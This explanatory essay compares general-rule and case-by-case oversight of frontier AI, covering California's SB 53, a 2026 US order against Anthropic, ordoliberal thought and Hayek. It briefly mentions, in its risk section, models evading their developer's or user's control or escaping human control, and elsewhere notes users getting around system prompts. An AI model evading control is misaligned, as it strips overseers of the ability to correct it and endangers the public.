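# Setting General Rules or Steering Outcomes: Two Approaches to Overseeing Advanced AI

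## What is the difference between setting a framework and steering outcomes?

Governments oversee advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in two broad ways. They can set general rules for every developer of a certain kind and let those developers decide what to build and release. They can also decide specific outcomes themselves, such as which model goes on the market, who may use it and which company receives public money. In practice they mix the two, and a single statute can contain both.

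Two measures from the United States show the difference. Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required every large developer of the most capable AI models to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the country. On 12 June 2026, the Trump administration directed a single company, Anthropic, to keep foreign nationals from using two of its models. Anthropic took both offline that day, according to ABC News in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The administration lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

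Setting a framework means overseeing an activity through general rules that are announced in advance, apply to everyone in a defined class, and leave particular results open. Steering outcomes means deciding those results case by case, through orders, approvals, subsidies, ownership or negotiated deals.

Both terms are descriptive labels for a much older distinction. In 1689 the English philosopher John Locke contrasted "established standing Laws" with "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) traces back to Aristotle the preference for general laws made well before the cases they settle. In the 1930s the economist Walter Eucken and two jurists at the University of Freiburg applied a similar idea to economic policy. *Ordoliberalism and Ordnungspolitik* (Vanberg, 2017) summarizes their version as the difference between shaping the rules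 of a game and intervening in its play.

Neither approach is better by definition. Outcome-steering relies on discretion, which is an official's freedom to decide a case when no rule settles the answer in advance. Many writers on the rule of law have distrusted discretion for that reason, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some scholars of administrative law call it "extravagant" and "absurd" to treat official discretion as inherently arbitrary. Ancient writers accepted that general rules handle some hard cases badly and that a judge has to consider those cases individually.

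### Frontier models, training compute and the risks at issue

Both American measures concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. "General-purpose" means that one model can do many kinds of work, from writing code to answering chemistry questions. Developers train models to do this work rather than programming each ability line by line. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they feed a model enormous quantities of text, images and audio, and a learning procedure adjusts the strengths of its internal connections (its "weights") when it makes mistakes. The first stage of training alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

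Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in this process. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, roughly a fifth of that threshold, and that xAI used about 4.6 × 10^26 to train Grok-3, more than four times the threshold.

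There is no single accepted definition of the frontier. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* counts a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released, so the threshold rises as developers train larger models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no compute threshold. Companies can check themselves against California's fixed number more easily than against either of these definitions, but that number will become a less accurate measure of the frontier over time. The legislature therefore told the state's Department of Technology to reconsider the definitions every year, with the first assessment due by January 2027.

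Very few organisations can afford to develop frontier AI. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* refers to "a handful", and puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. When Epoch searched for large models in 2025, it started with seven developers it knew had enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. A car safety law applies to many firms, but a law on frontier developers may apply to fewer than a dozen, all of which the legislators could name.

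The risks that governments cite vary a good deal in kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts them into three groups:

- malicious use, such as fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons;
- malfunctions, which range from fabricated information to a system that escapes human control;
- systemic risks from widespread use, including lost jobs and weakened human judgement.

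(The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, for large-scale harm from the most capable models.) California's legislators chose a much narrower target. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

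The World Internet Conference finds that some of these dangers already cause considerable harm, namely crime, damage to the information people rely on and failures in critical systems, but that the conditions that might trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood. Officials therefore risk locking in measures that do not work if they act early and leaving the public exposed if they wait, whether they write general rules or decide individual cases.

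### A four-part test

Four questions help determine whether a measure sets a framework or steers outcomes. They draw on the formal elements of the rule of law listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and on the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1944 demand that rules "fixed and announced" beforehand should bind the government too.

1. Is the measure general? It should describe a class of firms or models, and anyone who fits the description should fall under it.
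2. Can firms know it in advance? A developer should be able to work out its duties before it pays for a training run.
3. Does it bind the authority as well as the firm? There should be limits on what officials can demand, and a court that can hold them to those limits.
4. Does it fix conditions and leave the result open? When the measure takes effect, no official should have settled which model reaches the public or which company does well.

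The answers come in degrees. Applied to four common measures, they look roughly like this:

| Measure | General? | Known in advance? | Binds the authority? | Leaves the result open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty on every large developer to publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Largely | Yes |
| Licence to release a frontier model, for models that officials judge "safe and secure" | Yes | Only the need to apply | Weakly | No |
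| Subsidy to a chosen company | No | Rarely | Weakly | No |
| Order to one company to withdraw one model | No | No | Only as far as the statute behind it does | No |

SB 53 is a good example of the disclosure duty. It covers every developer that has trained a model above the compute line and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each developer writes its own plan and chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. If a developer breaks its plan, the state can penalise it up to $1 million per violation, but only through a court case brought by the Attorney General. The statute does not give any official the power to stop a release.

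A rule written in general terms can still target one company. Because there are so few frontier developers, a legislature could set a revenue or compute threshold that only one of them meets, which would in effect be an order naming that company. A fair test is whether the threshold can be justified without reference to which companies currently exceed it, and whether another company would cross it by growing.

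The order against Anthropic is at the opposite end. It named its target and took effect within hours. Anthropic said that the government had not specified its national security concerns, which left the company without a stated standard to meet or dispute. In a statement that ABC News carried, the company said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear". This amounts to accepting the power itself but asking for better answers to the second and third questions.

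A subsidy can steer outcomes even though it forbids nothing. An official who funds one AI company over its rivals is picking a result just as much as one who withdraws a model. The Freiburg economists and lawyers called such favours privileges. Vanberg explains that they worried the official would have to predict which firms will succeed, and that every firm would have a reason to lobby. A grant open to any developer that meets published conditions is closer to a general rule, but it still favours AI developers over everyone else, so whether it counts as general depends partly on how wide a class one has in mind.

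A licensing requirement with a vague standard falls between setting a framework and steering outcomes, because it is written as a general rule but applied case by case. Suppose a legislature forbids anyone to release a frontier model without approval, and tells an agency to approve models that are "safe and secure". Every developer knows it needs a licence, but none can tell beforehand whether it will get one, because the phrase does not say how much risk is too much or which tests count. Two officials could read the same test results and reach opposite decisions while both staying within the law, and a judge would struggle to say that either was wrong.

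A licensing scheme's design can move it closer to either approach. If the agency had to publish its tests and pass marks, decide by a deadline, give reasons and face appeals, the licence would resemble a driving licence, where an examiner rules on each candidate but the result depends on how the candidate drives. If the legislature instead let a minister refuse approval on any ground the minister thought relevant, the licence would differ little from a series of orders to single companies.

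Registration raises a similar problem in a milder form. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that developers register their most advanced models with the government and disclose, in confidence, their size, training data, test results and known risks. Developers would not have to meet any safety standard, but commercial buyers would have to check that a model is registered. The government could therefore halt a model quickly by suspending its registration if it found "significant enough risks". The duty to register sets a framework, but the power to suspend is as loosely defined as the "safe and secure" licence until someone writes down the grounds for using it. The test therefore works better on each power in a law than on the law as a whole.

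### Distinctions that are easy to confuse with this one

The word "framework" does not reliably show which approach is meant. SB 53 uses "frontier AI framework" for a company's own safety plan, and ABC News used "framework" for a federal scheme to examine models one by one. Four other distinctions cause more serious confusion.

Both frameworks and steering can be strict or lenient, though people often assume that frameworks are lenient and steering is strict. A legislature would be setting a strict framework if it required every frontier developer to pass a costly independent audit, on published criteria, before each release and fined those that skipped it a tenth of their revenue. The federal scheme just mentioned, which President Trump set up by executive order ten days before the directive to Anthropic, is very lenient. Developers may volunteer their most advanced systems for a security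 review lasting up to a month before release. The scheme is still closer to steering, because officials would be looking at one model at a time.

The choice between setting a framework and steering outcomes is also separate from the question of when to regulate. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence is Not a Race* distinguishes "upstream" regulation, which shapes how developers design and train a model, from "downstream" regulation, which deals with responsibility and remedies after harm has occurred. It argues that upstream regulation is unlikely to do much, because regulators rarely see the data and design choices that companies guard. That argument does not settle the choice between frameworks and steering, because either can be used early or late. A testing duty on all developers applies before harm and a liability law applies after it, and both are general rules.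 An official can steer before release by refusing a licence, or afterwards by ordering a model's withdrawal.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) describes a spectrum from broad requirements, such as that frontier systems be safe and secure, to exact ones, such as that developers test for dangerous capabilities under a set protocol. Either kind can apply to everyone and so form part of a framework, but vague principles leave more for officials to decide. Because the risks are poorly understood and safety practices are still young, the paper recommends starting with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and moving towards detailed rules over time. In the early years, many of the real decisions could therefore be made company by company. Much would depend on whether the regulator published its interpretation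 of a principle and applied the same interpretation to the next developer.

The phrase "outcome-based regulation" is misleading because it sounds like outcome-steering but usually refers to a general performance standard, which is a form of framework-setting. The regulator sets a minimum result for every regulated firm, but doesn't decide which firms will meet it, how, or with which products. A rule that any new car must stop within a set distance from a given speed is outcome-based, and so would be a rule that every frontier model must resist a published set of attempts to extract weapons instructions. The regulator would begin to steer only if it set a separate standard for one developer or waived the standard for another.

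## What did the ordoliberals argue, and what would they ask of AI policy?

Ordoliberalism is a German school of economics and law that holds that the state should build and police a competitive economy but should not direct what happens inside it. Walter Eucken founded it with his Freiburg colleagues Franz Böhm and Hans Großmann-Doerth, so historians also call it the Freiburg School.

The founders had watched two economic systems go wrong. Under the Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy from 1919 to 1933, the law protected property and contracts, and firms used contracts to form cartels, agreements among competitors to fix prices or share out customers. The legal scholar Joerges (2022) recounts in *Authoritarian Liberalism, authoritarian managerialism and the search for alternatives* that Böhm worked in the cartel department of the Ministry of Economics from 1926 and published an essay on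 private power while there. The Nazi government then left most firms in private hands but told them what to produce and at what price. According to Krieger and Nientiedt (2023) in *The Renaissance of Ordoliberalism in the 1970s and 1980s*, the school took shape in opposition to both the economics and the politics of that regime.

Eucken and Böhm concluded that concentrated power is dangerous whoever holds it. *AI Ethics and Ordoliberalism 2.0* (Wörsdörfer 2023) lists the three threats to freedom that Eucken saw: large companies and cartels, collective movements that subordinate the individual, and big government. Eucken also thought that private and public power reinforce each other. A firm with market power lobbies for tariffs and other protection, the government responds to its high prices with price controls, and both gain influence over everyone else.

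Böhm added that a company without serious competitors can in effect write its own private law, because its customers cannot reject its contract terms and go elsewhere. A business that has built its products around one developer's AI model, and cannot easily switch, has the same problem whenever that developer changes its terms of use.

### Ordering policy and process policy

Eucken studied any economy by asking which rules of the game prevailed in it. He meant more than statutes, and he counted market structure as part of the economic order. Two countries with identical laws might end up with several competing firms in one and a monopoly in the other, perhaps only because one company's research went well. So a government that only protects property (the policy of laissez-faire) may see the economic order change without any change in the law. A breakthrough at a single AI laboratory could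 cause such a change.

He therefore wanted the state to work continually on the order itself, a task he called *Ordnungspolitik*, or ordering policy. He contrasted it with *Prozesspolitik*, or process policy. The two correspond closely to framework-setting and outcome-steering. A law that forbids all dominant cloud providers from favouring their own AI models would be ordering policy, while a minister arranging cheap electricity for one laboratory would be process policy.

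Eucken's main complaint about process policy was that one intervention tends to require another. Suppose a government caps the price of computing time so that small AI firms can afford it. Providers then build fewer data centres, a queue forms, and officials have to decide which projects get the chips. They soon end up planning the industry, though nobody intended it.

The Freiburg writers worried that privileges and lobbying would lead to "refeudalisation", a return to a society in which people's legal position depends on the favours their group has won. Vanberg adds a problem of reputation, drawing on a 1977 article by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott. Even a well-informed government that makes the best decision each time can do badly, because people learn to anticipate its decisions. If lenders expect ministers to rescue a large AI company whenever a rescue looks sensible,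 they will lend to it too freely, which makes a rescue more likely.

Grégoire explains in *The EU's neoliberal constitutionalism(s)* that the early ordoliberals still accepted intervention in the market process when better rules would not suffice, as long as it was narrow and temporary and legislators then repaired the underlying rules. On that view, an emergency order against a single AI model could be tolerable if it lapsed quickly and a general law followed.

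### Eucken's principles, applied to AI developers

Eucken set out his programme in *Grundsätze der Wirtschaftspolitik* ("Principles of Economic Policy"), which appeared in 1952, two years after his death. His constituent principles describe the conditions a competitive economy requires. His regulating principles deal with faults that appear even when those conditions hold. Two more principles concern the state itself.

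| Kind | Principle | What Eucken wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Constituent | Working prices | Prices that competition sets, so that they show what is scarce |
| Constituent | Stable money | A money supply that grows by rule and leaves officials little leeway |
| Constituent | Open markets | No tariffs, barriers to entry or subsidies that keep failing firms alive |
| Constituent | Private property | Secure ownership, with competition to hold owners in check |
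| Constituent | Freedom of contract | Free agreements, except those that restrict competition |
| Constituent | Liability | Losses that fall on whoever took the decision and stood to profit |
| Constituent | Constancy of policy | Rules steady enough for firms to make long-term investments |
| Regulating | Monopoly control | An authority that prevents or supervises market power |
| Regulating | Income policy | Some redistribution, through moderately progressive taxes |
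| Regulating | Correction of external harms | Limits on damage that firms cause to others without paying for it |
| Regulating | Correction of abnormal supply | Remedies where a falling price brings out more supply instead of less |
| State | Limits on interest groups | A state that breaks up or restrains groups seeking favours |
| State | Order before process | A state that concentrates on rules and leaves transactions alone |

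Eucken never wrote about anything like AI, so what follows is an application of his principles. Working prices and stable money matter to AI firms only as they matter to any other firm. The principle of open markets is harder to apply because it can conflict with safety regulation. Eucken distrusted any measure that shields established companies, and he criticized even patents. A $10 million safety audit would be a trivial expense for a company with Anthropic's computing budget, but it could keep a newcomer out of the market. An ordoliberal would want safety duties to increase with a firm's size or its model's capability. SB 53 partly does this with its revenue threshold.

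Under Eucken's principle of freedom of contract, an agreement among the leading laboratories to delay their most powerful models would also count as a cartel, however good the motive. The ordoliberal alternative is a law that sets the same limit for every developer. Wörsdörfer is wary of industry self-regulation for a different reason: it lacks the force of law and may serve mainly to improve its members' image. His example is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support.

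Under the liability principle, a developer that profits from releasing a model should also pay for the harm the model causes, and taxpayers should not rescue the developer if it fails. Eucken applied the same principle to regulators. He was sceptical of regulation in general, partly because shareholders lose money when a rule damages their business, but the officials who wrote the rule do not.

Constancy of policy is hard to achieve in a field that changes every few months. Developers plan data centres years ahead and want stable thresholds, so California's annual review keeps its definitions current but gives developers somewhat less certainty. Eucken's treatment of money suggests another approach. He distrusted even independent central bankers with a fixed inflation target and preferred a predictable rate of growth in the money supply. Legislators could similarly publish a formula by which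 the compute threshold rises each year. If the formula turned out to be wrong, someone would still have to use judgement.

The ordoliberal principle that most clearly allows for AI safety rules is the correction of external harms. Eucken accepted that competition alone would not stop firms from harming outsiders, as polluters do, and that the state would have to step in. But he wanted it to intervene only under clearly defined conditions. The "safe and secure" licence would be too vague to meet that requirement.

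German merger law produced a similar dispute in the 1970s. The law allowed the economics minister to permit a merger that restricted competition if it brought sufficient benefits to the economy as a whole. Hans Otto Lenel, who had been Eucken's assistant, objected that this test was too vague to serve as a rule. He also complained that companies could challenge a refusal in court but nobody could challenge an approval. An AI licensing system could have the same defect if a developer could appeal against a refusal but people at risk from its model could not contest an approval.

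Eucken's principle helps legislators decide what form a safety rule should take, but it gives them very little guidance on how strict the rule should be. Pollution usually does its damage gradually, so legislators can measure it and adjust the rules, but a catastrophe of the kind SB 53 describes might happen before they could correct a rule that was too weak.

Two of the regulating principles would matter most if AI lowered wages. In 1980 the economist Wolfgang Stützel, whose work Krieger and Nientiedt discuss, argued that social policy should rely on open transfers of money, such as unemployment insurance, because they don't interfere with prices. By that reasoning, a government should support people who lose their jobs to AI rather than forbid companies to use it. The other principle concerns abnormal supply. When wages fall, workers may work longer hours to make up their income, which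 pushes wages down further. Eucken thought that a minimum wage could then be justified.

The Freiburg writers wanted the state to be a neutral referee. A government that owns shares in an AI company, or depends on one for military software, has a stake in which companies succeed. The Freiburg writers were less clear about how to keep the state neutral, which is difficult because a government normally enforces the rules that restrain it. Vanberg, who defends the school, concedes that its founders did not work out the constitutional safeguards in detail.

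### Ordoliberalism 2.0

Wörsdörfer has made the fullest attempt to carry the tradition over to AI, under the name "ordoliberalism 2.0". He thinks that public debate relies too heavily on voluntary ethics codes and proposes binding law built on nine values:

- respect for human rights;
- data protection and privacy;
- harm prevention and beneficence;
- non-discrimination and freedom from privileges;
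- fairness and justice;
- transparency and explainability;
- accountability and responsibility;
- democracy and the rule of law;
- environmental and social sustainability.

He makes two practical proposals. The first is AI legislation with independent audits of every high-risk system, a well-staffed regulator, and a right for affected people to complain and obtain redress. He finds the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, a step in the right direction but weak on enforcement. The second is tougher competition policy. Companies that want to merge in concentrated markets would have to prove that the merger does no harm, and authorities could reopen old mergers and, as a last resort, break companies up.

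The competition half takes Eucken's approach of using general rules against private power, and the ordoliberals of the 1940s had already recommended breaking up companies. Mandatory audits also fit this approach if the auditors apply published criteria.

The list of values fits ordoliberalism less well. Böhm used "non-discrimination" to mean that the state must not grant privileges, which restricts the government. Wörsdörfer extends the term to biased algorithms, which creates a duty for companies. That may be a good duty, but it comes from anti-discrimination law and has little to do with the Freiburg School. The length of the list is also a problem. Privacy can conflict with transparency, and fairness with open competition. Whoever settles those conflicts case by case has the discretion that Eucken wanted to remove.

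Wörsdörfer's Ordoliberalism 2.0 is closer to Wilhelm Röpke and Alexander Rüstow than to the Freiburg founders. He could point out that the tradition was never only about markets. Eucken wanted an order that was "humane" as well as functional, and his contemporaries Röpke and Rüstow thought that markets should serve a wider social life. But Eucken and Böhm disagreed with Röpke about how to make an economy humane. Röpke wanted the state to promote technologies that helped small businesses, because he considered small firms more humane. Eucken and Böhm gave priority to competition, and claimed that a competitive order would be both efficient and humane. Their claim may be false, but it gave officials a single aim instead of the nine values in Ordoliberalism 2.0.

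The same difficulty appears in a proposal from the Centre for European Policy, a think tank with offices in Freiburg and Berlin. Küsters and Wörsdörfer (2024), in *In Search of “Laws of Robotics”*, suggest that the EU formulate, or even mandate, parts of AI developers' system prompts. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from the developer that a chatbot processes along with every user's question. Küsters and Wörsdörfer regard these prompts as the "rules of the game" for AI and consider them better than tests of finished models, which in their view find problems only after they have arisen. They offer a draft instruction for each of the nine values and want citizens' assemblies to help write and revise the final text.

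A mandatory prompt would be general, and developers would know it in advance, but it would also determine part of what every chatbot in Europe tells its users, which ordering policy would normally leave to competition between developers. The drafts are also in tension with each other. Under one, the model must "avoid storing personal data unless necessary", and under another it must "save exchanges for potential appeals". The text does not specify which instruction prevails, so someone would have to decide.

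The contrast with testing is also weak, because a developer can test a model before releasing it. A prompt gives less control than a legal rule does. Küsters and Wörsdörfer acknowledge that models sometimes misread their instructions and that users find ways around them, and they call for more research. Their case for public involvement is more persuasive, because developers already make political choices when they write these prompts, usually without telling anyone. Publishing the prompts would be a more modest reform than dictating their content, and it would fit the ordoliberal tradition better.

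### Does ordoliberalism shield the economy from voters?

Rules that stop a government from granting favours can also stop it from doing what voters want. Critics often make this point under the label "authoritarian liberalism", which the constitutional theorist Hermann Heller coined at the end of the Weimar Republic. He meant a state that is forceful towards its citizens but leaves business alone. Many later writers have assumed he was describing the ordoliberals. Joerges, who once made the same mistake, points out that Heller's target was Carl Schmitt, the jurist who later served the Nazi regime, and that Heller mentioned nothing attributable to what became the Freiburg School.

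The political theorist Werner Bonefeld, however, directs the charge at the ordoliberals themselves, reading them as wanting a state strong enough to keep popular demands out of economic policy. Böhm's own work contains evidence for this. In the 1920s, the labour lawyer Hugo Sinzheimer and others on the left used the phrase "economic constitution" for plans to give workers a say in running the economy. Böhm gave it nearly the opposite meaning, a basic political decision in favour of competitive markets. In a passage that Grégoire quotes, he wanted that decision to come from "an authoritative leadership decision founded in expert knowledge".

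Grégoire sees the results in the European Union. The EU's treaties protect free movement, competition and budget discipline, and they rank above ordinary national laws, so a newly elected government cannot repeal them by passing a law. He does not regard the EU as a purely neoliberal project, but he questions how much room these rules leave for dealing with a crisis. Similarly, if a treaty forbade governments to own or favour an AI developer, voters who wanted a public laboratory could not get one by winning an election.

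Defenders have several replies, some stronger than others. Vanberg says that by a "strong state" the founders meant one whose constitution prevents it from giving in to lobbyists, which leaves it freer to serve the interests citizens share. Joerges supports part of this. He argues that Schmitt wanted politics to dominate the economy, while the ordoliberals wanted to bind politics to rules, and that some members of the school risked their lives resisting Hitler. But he also says that those who wrote the school's 1936 manifesto were not democrats and did not have a pluralist democracy in mind.

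He also doubts that the school had as much influence as its critics suppose. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court explicitly rejected the theory of an economic constitution in two judgments, and EU competition law gradually moved towards the economics of the Chicago School, which is more tolerant of large firms. This is a good answer to people who blame the ordoliberals for modern Europe, but it does not settle whether their programme would be good for AI, because ideas that had little influence can still be undemocratic.

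A better reply is that a democracy can choose its own rules. Eucken's doubts about patents show why it has to. A patent restricts competition but may also encourage invention, and economic theory cannot determine how much competition a society should give up for more invention. A parliament has to debate that, and it would also have to debate where to set an AI safety threshold.

The democratic objection is serious when a treaty or constitution puts a rule beyond the reach of ordinary majorities, or when experts who answer to nobody write it. It is much weaker against a statute like SB 53, which the next legislature can amend. Case-by-case power is not always closer to the voters, either. When an official takes a model off the market by letter, the public may have no chance to debate the decision beforehand.

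### Choosing a market first and writing the rules afterwards

Some critics think the founders were steering outcomes themselves. Eucken's student Leonhard Miksch wanted a market with many independent buyers and sellers of roughly equal capacity. A legislator who drafts rules to produce such a market has chosen an outcome, even though the rules are general in form.

Miksch went further and wanted an independent authority to set prices in industries that could not be split up, at the level full competition would have produced. Economists call this "as if" policy. For frontier AI, a regulator would have to work out what a leading developer would charge for its model if it had dozens of equal rivals, which the cost of training makes improbable. The regulator would then impose that price on a named company, which is clearly outcome-steering.

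The founders could answer that choosing the kind of market is different from choosing the winner. This holds for most of their programme, since a law against cartels or a limit on mergers shapes the market without deciding which company will do well in it. The distinction weakens as the number of companies falls. With two or three developers at the frontier, breaking one up comes close to deciding who will lead.

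Later ordoliberals abandoned much of this position. Krieger and Nientiedt report that by the 1970s many of them had accepted Friedrich Hayek's objection that nobody can know what price competition would have produced, and that they turned from correcting the behaviour of dominant firms to preventing dominance. Joerges describes a larger change under Böhm's student Ernst-Joachim Mestmäcker, in which the school's main concern moved from private economic power to public regulation that hinders competition. An ordoliberal of 1936 would probably have looked first at the power of the largest AI developers, while one of Mestmäcker's generation would probably have started with the rules that governments were writing for those developers.

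## What did Hayek argue, and does it hold for AI?

Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), an Austrian-born economist, spent much of his career explaining why governments cannot direct an economy well. He was close to the Freiburg School and often wrote for *Ordo*, the journal that Eucken and Böhm founded in 1948. He made three arguments against steering outcomes, and they do not apply equally well to AI. Opponents of AI regulation usually cite only the one about the limits of what officials can know.

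### Dispersed knowledge

Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the facts needed to find the best use of resources exist only as scattered, incomplete and often contradictory pieces of knowledge in the minds of millions of people. If one person knew every available resource and everything people wanted, the task would be a problem of pure logic, but nobody does. Many of these facts concern what Hayek called "the particular circumstances of time and place". A shipper, for example, earns a living by knowing which steamers are about to sail half empty. This kind of knowledge goes out of date quickly and is lost when statisticians add up things that differ in location or quality. A central board therefore cannot collect it, and the "man on the spot" has to make the decisions. Economists call the difficulty of using such scattered knowledge the knowledge problem.

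The man on the spot also needs to know how his plans fit with everyone else's, and he gets most of that information from prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for the metal. Likewise, if computing chips run short and the price of each AI query rises, a firm can switch to a smaller model without knowing what caused the shortage.

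Hayek's argument is strongest for the uses of AI, because no ministry can know which tasks a model would do well in a particular law office or farm. An official list of approved uses would therefore be wrong in many places. The argument is weaker for dangerous capabilities. Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge available, although someone would still have to choose them. Whether a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen is largely a scientific question that a small team of biologists with access to the model can investigate. Prices do not help much here, because a model's price rarely reflects the risk to people who never bought it.

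### Rules that people can plan around

*The Evolution of Rule of Law in Hayek's Thought, 1935-1955* (Ealy, 2010) traces Hayek's thinking about the rule of law to his work on central planning. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek compared general rules to signposts, and planning to telling people which road to take.

Hayek's economic argument for general rules was that people can use their own knowledge only if they can predict what the state will do. When officials decide each case on the circumstances of the moment, they make it harder for everyone else to plan, including AI developers who want to build data centres. His moral argument was that general rules are impartial. Legislators cannot use a rule to favour anyone if they cannot foresee whom it will help. Once a government knows how its decision will affect particular people, it is choosing between them.

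Hayek did not oppose regulation in general. He called "laissez faire" a misleading description of liberal policy. He accepted building regulations and factory laws, even unwise ones, as long as legislators meant them to be permanent and nobody used them to favour or harm particular people. A duty on every frontier developer to test its models could meet those conditions. He was more suspicious of words such as "fair" and "reasonable" in a statute, because they leave the decision to a judge or an official. A licence for models that are "safe and secure" is open to the same objection.

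In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek (1960) described ideal law as a "once-and-for-all" command addressed to unknown people. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, published from 1973, he contrasted this kind of law with the commands that run an organisation, which give particular people tasks that serve a known purpose. Hayek argued that a society has no single purpose, so its rules should apply to "an unknown and indeterminable number of persons and instances" (quoted in Dickinson, 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*).

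Frontier AI fits this description badly, because legislators can name most of the companies that a compute threshold will cover. Hayek anticipated part of this problem in 1944, when he admitted that factory laws have short-run effects on known people and asked only that those effects not guide the legislator. He also admitted that his distinction blurs as these effects become more important. In frontier AI they are nearly always important, because there are so few developers.

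Hayek also claimed that the content of a rule often matters less than enforcing it on everyone, as with driving on the left or the right. This is true of rules that coordinate people, such as a standard format for reporting AI incidents, but not of a limit on dangerous capabilities, because a regulator could enforce the limit on everyone and still set it far too high.

### Predicting patterns

In his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*, Hayek (1974) blamed accelerating inflation on fellow economists who had advised governments to keep up total spending to maintain employment. He thought they trusted the link between spending and employment because they could measure it. He believed the true cause of unemployment was a mismatch between the goods people wanted and the industries where people worked, which economists ignored because they could not measure it.

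Hayek argued that an economy depends on too many particular facts, and too many connections between them, for anyone to predict individual events. People can still predict patterns. He compared this to watching a ball game. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles at each moment could probably predict the result, but nobody can know all that. A spectator who knows the rules can still predict what kinds of moves the players will make. Hayek concluded that policymakers should act like gardeners, who provide good conditions for growth, rather than craftsmen, who shape the result.

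An AI regulator can make pattern predictions too. It can reasonably expect competing developers to spend too little on safety if outsiders bear most of the harm, and that expectation can justify a general rule. Predicting which company will have the best model in 2030 takes far more knowledge of particular facts, which supports the Freiburg objection to subsidies for chosen firms. But Hayek's complaint about measurement also applies to general rules. Legislators like to base rules on training compute partly because engineers can measure it, but a model's danger also depends on things that are harder to measure.

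A single model, however, is much easier to study than an economy. Testers can ask it the same question thousands of times and record how often it gives usable instructions for a weapon, even though they cannot foresee everything users will do with it. Hayek's argument is therefore a strong objection to officials trying to decide whether a model will benefit society, but a much weaker objection to officials stopping a model because tests have found a specific danger.

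### Where Hayek parted from the Freiburg School

Eucken and Hayek both wanted the state to set general rules and leave results open, but they disagreed about where good rules come from. Eucken and the other Freiburg writers thought a society decides on its economic order. Hayek thought people had stumbled on the price system without understanding it, and that law and custom had mostly grown the same way, as people kept the practices that worked. He doubted anyone understood a society well enough to design its rules from scratch.

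Hayek and the ordoliberals differ in degree. In his 1955 Cairo lectures, Hayek too wanted "to adjust our rules" so that the spontaneous forces of society would work as well as possible. (Ronald Hamowy quotes the lectures in his introduction to *The Constitution of Liberty*.) On AI, an ordoliberal would probably ask what a competitive market requires and draft a law to produce it. A follower of Hayek would start with the existing law on contracts, property and injury, and change it where it had visibly failed.

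Hayek also had less faith than Eucken in competition authorities. He disliked monopoly, which he described in 1945 as a halfway house between competition and central planning, but he thought an agency with discretion over individual companies was itself dangerous. In the last volume of *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1979), he preferred a general rule under which courts would refuse to enforce agreements in restraint of trade and injured parties could sue for damages. Under such a rule, a court could refuse to uphold an exclusive deal between a cloud provider and an AI laboratory, but no agency could order the laboratory to split up.

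### The common-law case against AI statutes

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, draws on Hayek to argue that legislatures should write very little new law for AI. He prefers the common law, the rules that judges in English-speaking countries have built up case by case. He thinks existing rules on negligence, defective products, fraud and defamation can deal with most of the harm AI causes.

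Defamation is one of his examples. ChatGPT falsely stated that Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had gone to prison for bribery. Courts can handle such a case without a new statute, because defamation law has never required a human author. A company can be liable if it designed the system carelessly, or if it learned of the false statement and kept publishing it.

He admits that other cases are harder. A self-driving car might swerve to avoid an obstacle that isn't there, and nobody may be able to trace the mistake to a particular decision by its maker. Courts could leave the loss with the victim, make the manufacturer pay without proof of fault, or presume the manufacturer was careless unless it proves otherwise. They could also compare the system's record with the average harm that humans and other AI systems cause at the same task, as the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has proposed.

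Dickinson thinks legislators lack the knowledge to do better. To regulate self-driving cars well, they would have to understand the sensors and software, and how much risk people in each place will accept for convenience. Statutes are also hard to repeal, and large companies help to write them. He cites early twentieth-century elevator laws as a warning. Many US states barred anyone under 18 from operating an elevator that travelled faster than 200 feet per minute. Minnesota required licensed attendants, but only in cities of more than 50,000 people.

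The elevator example is weaker than he suggests. Elevators became safe under a mixture of court rulings and legislation, including laws that required safety clutches and automatic doors, so their history does not show that court rulings alone would have been enough. His other examples, such as printing and comic books, carried no risk of a sudden physical catastrophe. Courts mostly act after someone has been harmed, and a company whose model contributed to thousands of deaths might be unable to pay the damages.

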